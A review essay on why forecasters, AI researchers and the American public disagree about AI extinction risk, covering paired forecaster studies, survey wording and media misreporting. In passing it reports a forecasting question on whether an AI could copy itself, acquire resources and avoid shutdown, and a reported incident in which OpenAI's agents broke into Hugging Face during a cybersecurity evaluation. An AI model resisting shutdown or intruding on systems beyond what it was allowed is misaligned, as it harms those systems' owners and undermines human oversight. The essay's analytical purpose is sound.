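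Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. This figure averages over both possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecasters thought each was.

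Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the strength of a good question with an example that also shows why the effect is so small. A sceptic starts with an estimate of 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of the alarming answer. That answer would raise the estimate to 3.4%, and the other would lower it to 0.4%. More than tripling an estimate is a big change, but 3.4% is still far below 25%.

The two sides were also looking for different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research. The sceptics cared about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, because theoretical arguments did little to persuade them. Near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, would have done little to change either side's views.

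### Fast and slow pictures of the future

Although their risk estimates differed, both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about when AI will have displaced humans as the main force deciding the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

Over a thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes the sceptics' figure as a 30% chance of catastrophe. "Catastrophe" slightly overstates the result, because the outcomes included a large fall in how people rate their own well-being, as well as extinction and the loss of half the population. Still, some of the sceptics found their own numbers worrying,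 and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups' disagreement over dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that even a very capable AI would find it difficult to kill everyone. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be as bad for us. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps, while the sceptics suspected that one of the steps would fail. Both starting points are defensible, and it is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would refute either.

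Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar result without bringing anyone together. In a version revised in September 2026, they used three language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI and to compare optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were over causes and effects, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts and 11% over values. Current facts made up 39% of what the speakers relied on, but only 19% of what they disagreed about. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

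The numbers depend on the language models' judgement, and the models often had to fill in premises that the speakers never stated. Two human reviewers found no problems with 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check did not cover how the clashes were sorted. One podcaster also chose the guests. Even so, the main division that Koçak and colleagues found, between AI as something people design and AI as something whose behaviour emerges unforeseen, is very close to Field's distinction between tools and agents. Three quite different methods suggest that different expectations about the future are a large part of the disagreement.

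### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to putting a number on extinction risk, have given the most detailed account of the view that AI will transform society slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) places AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still transform almost everything, as electricity did. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", a habit they see in both utopian and catastrophic forecasts. They mean "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

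The prediction rests on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in the legal journal Jotwell uses law firms as an example. A new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion is the slow process of getting firms to use the tool. Most recent progress has been invention. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan adds that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. A course summary from Aalborg University gives the conclusion that the effects will take decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control.

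This would explain how well-informed people can disagree about the same technology. Someone who follows the models sees rapid invention, while someone who follows offices and hospitals sees slower diffusion. Axios describes a manager who uses AI mostly for searching and writing better emails, and an Anthropic employee who spends all day watching it improve. The superforecasters similarly expect very capable AI this century and a transfer of power centuries later.

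A dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe before any customer has adopted it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, which did not depend on anyone buying a product. The incident had already alarmed Washington by September, according to Axios. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect employment to change slowly, but a weaker reason to expect time to react to an accident or an attack.

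A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, raises a different objection. In an interview, Narayanan described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most of a company's big decisions to AI. The post's writer doubts that AI capable of this should be called "normal". The disagreement is partly about wording, but it shows that "normal technology" could accurately describe the AI of 2025 and still be wrong as a prediction about later AI.

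O'Donovan and colleagues infer too much from the UCL survey when they conclude that most AI researchers see AI as a normal technology. They base this on how few respondents named existential risk as their main worry, but half of the same researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, which people don't usually say about a technology like electricity.

### Distance from the laboratory

Sociologists have also studied how confidence in a technology depends on a person's distance from it. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) draws on earlier work, including his own history of nuclear missile guidance, to argue that the most confident people are those who use or promote a technology without making it. The builders are rather uncertain because they know how the results came about, and outsiders who distrust the technology are uncertain too. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification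 to expect builders to trust a technology most and people who know nothing about it to be afraid. The "trough" is the dip where the confident users sit on a graph of uncertainty against distance.

O'Donovan and colleagues believe that AI fits the pattern, and that the researchers closest to it are more uncertain than the public debate suggests. But their survey measured the variety of researchers' worries. The researchers named dozens, and each might have been quite certain about their own. The survey also has no clear group one step further from AI to compare them with. If anything, its comparison of employers points the other way. Researchers in companies, who are presumably closer to commercial AI than those in universities, more often said that the public worries too much.

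The trough may describe doubt about assurances fairly well but get doubt about warnings backwards. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The company's head of alignment science, who stayed, put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at over 10%. These people are close to the technology and clearly lack confidence that anyone can control it. Yet they seem very sure that it will soon be extremely powerful, while many users further from the technology doubt this.

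It is also unclear who is closest to AI. Coxon worked at a laboratory, but most NeurIPS authors have never trained a model as large as those laboratories build, and a programmer who uses one all day may know its faults better than either. Lahsen, drawing on interviews and observation, found that the producers and users of climate models were also hard to tell apart, and that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their own models' shortcomings.

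According to Axios, laboratory staff work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on future ones months ahead. If this early access explains their alarm, outsiders who follow the field should become more worried as each model comes out. The rise in the ESPAI median between 2023 and 2024 is compatible with this explanation, but also with several others. A lead of a few months also cannot account for disagreements that have lasted for years.

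There is no good figure for how many AI laboratory staff are alarmed. Axios describes a type of Anthropic employee, not a specific person, and the press hears more from people who resign in protest than from colleagues who are content.

### Careers, money and peers

People choose their work partly because of what they already believe, and this alone can produce a large gap in opinion between groups. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 machine-learning researchers are very worried about AI. Half of them move into safety research, along with 1% of the other 900. The safety field then has 59 people, of whom 50, or 85%, are very worried. Among the 941 who stay, the share has dropped from 10% to about 5%. A survey would find this gap even though nobody had learned anything or changed their mind.

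Careers do not always follow this pattern. Some worried people leave AI altogether, and others join the leading companies hoping to make them safer. The selection effect is probably still strong, so agreement among safety researchers is weak evidence that they are right. Likewise, a lack of concern in a field that worried people tend to leave is weak evidence that concern is unwarranted. But selection cannot fully explain the disagreement, because it sorts people by their opinions without explaining how they formed them.

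O'Donovan and colleagues recommend being sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it. This applies to many people on both sides of the disagreement. Researchers at AI companies earn their living from AI, and some will own shares. Many safety researchers depend on funders who give because they consider the risk serious, and these researchers would have less work if it turned out to be small. Safety staff at AI companies have both kinds of interest.

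If money were the main influence, industry researchers should be clearly less worried than academics, but there is little evidence that they are. In Field's survey, the industry average on whether catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.3 points higher, but it seems to come from only 14 people, and a difference of that size could easily be chance. Neither ESPAI's 2023 round nor the UCL survey found a notable difference between the two groups on extinction risk. However, these comparisons cover industry as a whole, and nobody has separately surveyed staff at the few companies with the most money at stake.

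Interests also don't predict what individuals do. Coxon quit the job, and the head of alignment science gave a figure that was unlikely to reassure investors. Axios notes, though, that unnamed critics are quick to call such warnings marketing.

One result from the paired study suggests a less cynical kind of social influence. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, since people whose reasoning you trust have probably seen something new if they change their minds, but they could not rule out conformity. Either way, sceptics and worried researchers look to different people, so news that changes one group's views may take a long time to reach the other.

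## What the public thinks and how polls measure it

Few members of the public have a career or research grant that depends on whether AI is dangerous. In September and October 2026, soon after many people inside the industry issued warnings, several American pollsters asked the public about the dangers of AI. Most respondents were worried, but how many feared the end of humanity is harder to determine because each pollster worded the question differently.

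The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of a poll Public First carried out for the news site Politico. Other polls appear in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC Center (AP-NORC) poll on the pace of AI development.

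| Poll | Sample and date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults online, 13–15 September | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Quinnipiac | U.S. adults, published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
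| YouGov | U.S. adults, 2026 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | Concerned: 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| AP-NORC | U.S. adults, published in October | Speed of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The margin of error is plus or minus 2.2 percentage points in the Politico poll and 2.5 in the CBS poll. These margins cover only the chance variation that comes from choosing a sample. They do not include the effects of question wording, which can be much larger, or of people not answering.

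Non-response is a problem even in careful polls. In June 2025 Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 members of a panel that it now recruits by post from randomly chosen addresses. Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 88% of invited panellists responded, but the rate falls to 3% when it accounts for everyone who never joined the panel or later dropped out. That is well below ESPAI's 15%, though the bias is probably smaller. People join the panel to answer surveys on many subjects, so few can have joined because of their views on AI. Pew also adjusts its results to match the population on age, education, past vote and other characteristics.

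### One result, three headlines

An editor with the Politico figures could choose any of these headlines:

- 17% of Americans think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity.
- 37% of Americans see at least a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity.
- 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

All three are accurate. The 37% is everyone who answered "significant" or "almost certain", and the 63% also includes those who answered "moderate".

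Several outlets reported the largest figure and exaggerated what it meant. The poll measured a judgement about risk, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* described it as fear, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described it as terror. Politico's own summary, that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day", is too weak, because even someone who considers the risk tiny thinks that AI could do it.

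The cut-off even changes how divided the two parties' voters look. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters answered "almost certain". Adding those who answered "significant" brings the totals to 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters. The Express Tribune gives totals of 60% and 70% when "moderate" is also included. A reporter could therefore write that the two groups agree or that they are ten points apart.

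Nobody can turn these answers into a P(doom), because respondents decided for themselves what "moderate" meant. Three people who put the chance at 1%, 10% and 40% might all have chosen "moderate". The median estimate among AI researchers in ESPAI's 2024 round was 10%, and someone with that estimate could reasonably have answered either "moderate" or "significant".

### Concern and likelihood

Quinnipiac's 73% is higher than Politico's 63%, but Quinnipiac's respondents did not necessarily think the danger was more likely. They reported how concerned they were, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. The phrase "could potentially threaten" is also weaker than a claim that AI will end humanity.

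Research in Germany suggests that people judge how likely an AI scenario is separately from how risky it is. Brauner and colleagues asked a representative sample about many possible developments in AI. PsyPost reports little or no correlation between the two judgements, so a high risk rating is poor evidence that people expect the scenario to happen.

Far fewer people agree when a pollster asks about likelihood. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Karger and colleagues found that when people are asked for a number, the answer format alone can change their estimates of extinction risk enormously. The 35% probability from LEAP's public panel was for a disaster far smaller than extinction.

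Most other evidence on wording comes from comparing separate polls, which is weaker than a random experiment because the samples and dates also differ. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. A month later, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. Threatening civilisation is a wider category than ending the human race, and it is easier to believe something is possible than to be concerned about it, so the 15-point difference is to be expected. The similarity between Reuters' 61% and Politico's 63% is not good evidence that opinion stayed the same for three years.

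In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of "AI", and 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That is below the 46% for AI in April 2023 and below the 2026 AI figures for both liberals and conservatives. It should be at least as high as the figure for AI alone, since technologies include both AI and nuclear weapons. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine, as it seemed to in ESPAI when the question mentioned losing control of AI. News between the surveys could also explain some of the difference.

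Respondents report more worry about some AI concerns than others, rather than saying they are worried about anything a pollster mentions. When Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 such concerns, the possibility that AI systems might suffer came clearly last.

### What people mention without a prompt

People can think human extinction is likely and still not treat AI as an important political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two made up 25% of the total, so only about 2 of the 27 percentage points, or roughly 7% of that group, named AI. Among everyone else, the share was about 5%. The percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether people named AI as a top issue.

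The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, because a voter who chose health care and the cost of living may also care about a third issue. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affect their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Some of the 27% may also have said "likely" without having thought much about it before being asked.

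Open-ended poll questions avoid suggesting extinction to respondents. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. That group then gave their main reason in their own words. The most common was that AI erodes human abilities and connections (27%), followed by false or misleading information (18%), concerns about people's ability to control AI (17%) and use for crime or other bad purposes (11%).

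The 17% amounts to only about 10% of all adults. Even that overstates fear of rogue AI, because Pew's example of an answer about control came from a man who thought society would regulate too slowly. The UCL team had the same difficulty sorting researchers' worries, and the two surveys gave similar results. Neither the public nor the researchers often named the end of humanity first.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults answering questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April. When asked how they felt about AI in general, a third gave replies that the analysts classed as "concerned but mixed". The most common worries were weak regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. A few people said that even the builders of AI do not seem to feel in control.

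Slingshot's respondents also answered differently when a question was more specific. Most opposed AI in war when asked about it in general, but a plurality supported it after hearing that the U.S. military had used AI to help identify over 2,000 targets in Iran. The second question stressed speed, which may have encouraged support. It also followed several other questions about AI companies and war, which may have affected the answers.

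Even when polls ask about the danger from AI itself, people often worry more about other threats. Quinnipiac asked which worried respondents more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS found the same order. In 2023 YouGov asked about AI and other ways the human race might end, and at least four of the others concerned more Americans than AI did.

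### Before and after the September warnings

The autumn polls closely followed alarming news, so the answers may not last. But general unease about AI was already there. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). In September the figure was 53%, so the warnings do not appear to have raised it.

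Views on speed were also fairly stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% for "too quickly" in February, and AP-NORC found 64% for "too fast" in October. The other answers differed more. Pew found 19% for "about the right pace", 2% for "too slowly" and 16% for "not sure", while AP-NORC found 27% for "about right" and 8% for "too slow". AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so it evidently gave people little opportunity to say they were unsure. Perhaps people with no firm view mostly chose "about right" or "too slow" when they had to pick an answer. YouGov's early May poll, also taken before the September news, found a higher figure of 71% for the view that AI is moving too fast.

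The effect on fear of extinction is less clear, since neither Politico nor Quinnipiac has a matching result from August. YouGov has repeated its question for years, so it gives the best long-run picture. The share of people very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 43% that November (YouGov, 2023). It fell to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov noted at the time that it rose again during 2025, well before the latest warnings.

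Liberals account for much of the change since 2023. That year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

Some other recent polls also show a party divide. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18–21 September. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Just before the summer, the parties had been close on that question, at 71% and 66%, according to YouGov (2026). Republicans may have followed President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, but the pollsters asked different questions, and CBS reported that views did not closely follow party. It is too early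 to say that AI has become a partisan issue like climate change.

### Distrust of companies and support for slowing down

Polls show doubt about safety assurances more readily than doubt about warnings. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), while only 3% had a lot. This distrust predates the September news. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 82% of voters did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has recently fallen.

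People who distrust a company's leaders may still believe their warnings. Politico's poll asked about AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents thought these leaders meant it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% distrusted AI leaders. If both samples represent the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust AI leaders but think their warnings are sincere (74% plus about 50%, minus 100%). Similarly, many of Slingshot's respondents took Elon Musk's warnings about AI seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the danger, and several pointed out that he was building the thing he warned about.

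Many Americans distrust both AI companies and the government's ability to regulate them. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 59% of respondents had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the U.S. government could regulate it. About four in ten AP-NORC respondents trusted neither party on AI. Even so, 65% of the 1,330 adults surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in early 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

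Quinnipiac's respondents were even more united on independent safety standards. 86% would require AI companies to meet them even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Because the question mentioned slower development, this result is stronger than general approval of safety would be. Most of the public therefore supports the precautionary rule, at least in the mild form that Tegmark compares with the rules for nuclear reactors. Respondents did not have to say who would set the standards or how strict they should be, and Ball expects the problems to start with those questions.

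Support for stopping is much lower and depends on the alternatives offered. Besides the Politico, Quinnipiac and AI Policy Institute polls, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow down or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
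| Politico, September 2026 | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue because of its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including a stop and a slowdown | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Politico offered no middle option, and 48% chose a pause. When a slowdown was an option, only 30% chose to stop. Many of those who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if offered one, as might some who chose to continue. The Fox question has the opposite weakness, because few people will say they oppose being careful.

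CBS also found that more people wanted to slow AI development than to stop it completely, which very few favoured. Yet most of the same respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both are possible only if China also slows down or is already far enough behind. The pollsters did not ask respondents to choose between slowing down and outpacing China, so nobody knows which they would prefer.

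### Comparing the public with experts

In 2024, Pew also asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts based in the United States the same questions (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The first two rows below are as eWeek reported them.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
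| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will harm them personally | 43% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years | 23% | 73% |

The gap is very wide, but it is weak evidence of what experts think about catastrophe, because they can expect large benefits and large risks at once. Pew Research Center also warns that the expert results represent only the experts who took part.

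In both groups, 62% leaned towards excitement or concern, and the other 38% felt both equally or gave no answer. The review of earlier surveys in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* also found that many people choose a middle answer when one is available. Reporting only the 51% and the 11% leaves these people out, and a poll without a middle option would push them to choose a side.

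In their survey of AI scientists, Bao and colleagues looked at risks and benefits separately. They used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar combinations of answers, and described the groups as indifferent, sceptical, ambivalent and positive. The ambivalent group, who saw both risks and benefits as high, was about twice as large among the scientists as among the public. "Sceptical" presumably means having a low opinion of AI, not doubting warnings about it.

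This may not conflict with Pew's finding that the middle groups are the same size, because someone who is slightly excited and slightly concerned belongs in Pew's middle group but not among Bao's ambivalent scientists. When Pew asked the public in 2025 to rate risks and benefits separately, only 15% rated both as high. In an earlier study, *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues sorted 2,700 Americans by the risks and benefits they perceived, because a single scale from hostile to enthusiastic hides such differences.

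People who use AI often tend to be less worried about it in general, but those who say they know a great deal about it tend to be more worried about extinction. In Pew's 2025 survey, 42% of people who interacted with AI several times a day or more were more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who did so least often. In YouGov's late-2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. ESPAI showed a similar pattern, but neither survey establishes whether familiarity leads to concern or concern leads to familiarity. YouGov's respondents also rated their own knowledge, and some may have overestimated it.

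Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general between 2023 and 2025, according to Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. The main reason was that people thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted opinions of AI scientists much less well than opinions of climate scientists, though the study ended before the gap between liberals and conservatives appeared in the 2026 polls. An appeal to expert consensus on AI may therefore persuade fewer people than a similar appeal on other subjects, whatever the experts' position.

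Most of these polls are American, but people in Germany and Britain are also uneasy about AI. Brauner's German respondents expected AI to stay and tended to see it as risky, with limited benefits. Brauner was unsure whether this reflected German culture or the choice of topics, and wanted to repeat the study elsewhere. The British public was already more pessimistic than AI researchers in 2023, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a further rise in worry around the time of the September 2026 warnings.

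### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

Some critics object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The researchers then compared how concerned people were about each kind of danger.

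Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate ones. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic ones, which fits what people say in open-ended polls. With a sample this large, a big drop in concern about immediate risks would probably have shown up, so the result is good evidence that reading an alarming headline doesn't make an ordinary person forget about bias or misinformation.

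Hoes and Gilardi's result is weaker evidence about the effects of months of heavy coverage. People can become more concerned about one danger without becoming less concerned about another, but newspapers, regulators and funders have limited pages, staff and money, so they have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves the question open for institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Testing that claim would require tracking budgets and legislation, which opinion polls don't measure.

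## How surveys and expert warnings are reported

Few people see the questionnaires behind the figures on AI risk. Most learn what experts think from headlines, talks or social media posts, which usually shorten the results. Some shortened versions make researchers sound more frightened than they are and others less, sometimes when reporting the same number.

### A 5% probability and 5% of researchers

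In the 2023 ESPAI, the median researcher gave extinction or something similar a probability of 5%. The news site Decrypt reported in 2024 that "only around 5%" of researchers saw a high chance of extinction, mistaking the median probability for a share of researchers. At least half of the respondents answered 5% or more, and 38% to 51%, depending on the question, answered 10% or more.

Sundin reports in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 50 of 559 people (9%) in the 2022 round put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or higher. Decrypt's share could therefore be right only if "high" meant well above 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite mistake with LEAP, reporting an expected share of votes as a probability.

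Other outlets treated the 5% as a probability but still changed its meaning. Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* (2024) describes a majority who thought there was a 5% chance, when the majority had said at least 5%. It therefore understates the probability, and it overstates the event by leaving out disempowerment. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, though the means for the two questions it described were 16.2% and 14.4%. Gizmodo wrote that roughly half of the survey's optimists gave extinction a non-zero chance, which suggests that the other half ruled it out. In fact, 48% of the optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the other half included anyone who answered 1% or 2%.

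Vox overstated the researchers' concern. Explaining the same median from the 2016 round, it wrote that the researchers above 5% considered extinction "overwhelmingly likely", but that group would include someone who answered 6%. This looks like a slip rather than an attempt to frighten anyone, because the rest of the article is careful and mentions that a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome no chance.

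The survey team also made a small mistake. IFLScience quotes it as writing that up to 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10 percent" chance, but the correct phrase is "at least 10%". The 51.4% figure comes from the question about losing control of AI, which had a median answer of 10%. If more than half of the respondents had answered above 10%, the median would have been higher.

One headline also overstated the criticism of the survey. Scientific American titled its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, but the article reports only that some researchers were concerned about bias, and its subheading uses the words "may have been biased". Showing that a survey exaggerates a risk would require knowing how large the risk is.

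### Half of AI researchers and the aeroplane

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harm from social media and AI. In their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, they said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humanity will go extinct because it cannot control AI. They asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane after half of its engineers had given it a 10% chance of crashing.

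The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The team contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 replied. Of these, 162 answered the question about human inability to control AI, and 81 gave a probability of 10% or more, according to Sundin. "Half" is therefore correct for those who answered this question. But Harris and Raskin left out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which the question also covered. They also used the version of the question that drew higher answers. The median answer among the 149 people who answered the more general version was 5%.

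The relevant response rate for the AI Impacts survey is 17%, the share of people contacted who took part. Sundin objects that the rate is 4%, based on 162 answers from 4,271 people, but AI Impacts showed each wording only to a random subset of respondents, as it did again in 2023.

A sample of 162 is still small, and chance alone could move the result by about eight percentage points either way. But the share was almost the same, 51%, among 661 people in the 2023 round. Sundin's headline, which denies that 50% of researchers hold this view, therefore goes too far. His argument that authors at two conferences do not represent all AI researchers is stronger.

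Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) repeated the claim in a March New York Times article, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. They restored the words about disempowerment but seem to have combined parts of different results. The table assumes that their "half" is the same as the talk's.

| Part of the claim | In the essay | In the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" | People with a paper at either of two conferences, whatever their seniority or employer |
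| How many answered | Over 700 | 738 took part, and 162 answered this question |
| Cause of the disaster | Future AI systems | Human inability to control future AI systems |
| Share giving at least 10% | Half | 81 of 162 |

The television presenter Lester Holt described the result more accurately and in fewer words. In an interview with Harris and Raskin, transcribed in the post *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, he told viewers that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. That matches the 48% who gave this answer to the question with five outcomes, which most respondents saw.

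At the other end, BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* left out the 10% figure. According to its full headline, half of researchers believe that AI "could" cause extinction. Read literally, this understates the evidence, because about three-quarters of the 2022 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome some chance. But it probably sounds more alarming, because readers can't tell whether "could" means a 1% or a 60% chance.

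The aeroplane comparison has problems even when the numbers are right. Most of the respondents had not built the systems in question, and their probability had no deadline, whereas the comparison describes a flight about to leave. Sundin adds that neither a plane nor a blueprint existed in 2023, and compares the survey to asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be. The aeroplane comparison is fair in one respect, since people accept only far smaller risks than 10% when their own lives are at stake.

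### From "most worried" to "not concerned"

The UCL survey was misreported in the opposite direction. Researchers named the one thing that worried them most, and 3.4% of their answers mentioned existential risk. Karanam, who coded the answers, reports this correctly in the body of her article, but in her headline she asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers that the survey "suggests not". The mistake therefore began with a member of the survey team rather than a journalist.

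Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) repeats it. The sentence under the headline correctly refers to researchers' top concern, but the writer later states as fact that most researchers "aren't worried about existential risk", although UCL never asked them whether they were.

The same article calls the respondents the people "actually building the systems", though most of them worked in universities or research organisations. The New York Times essay had described conference authors in much the same way. One writer wanted to show that the builders are afraid and the other that they are not, but both made their respondents sound closer to the leading companies than most of them probably were.

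O'Donovan and colleagues ask readers "not to read too much into these results", partly because respondents will have understood the terms differently. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) relays the further caution that researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived. Intelligibberish's April 2026 article doesn't give the date of the survey, so readers couldn't tell from it that the answers were almost two years old.

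### A resignation and a personal estimate

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." By the next day Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

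Coxon's post reported what his colleagues believe. In his own post, Hubinger gave his own probability and said that Anthropic, his employer, does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints much of both posts, including Hubinger's statement that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

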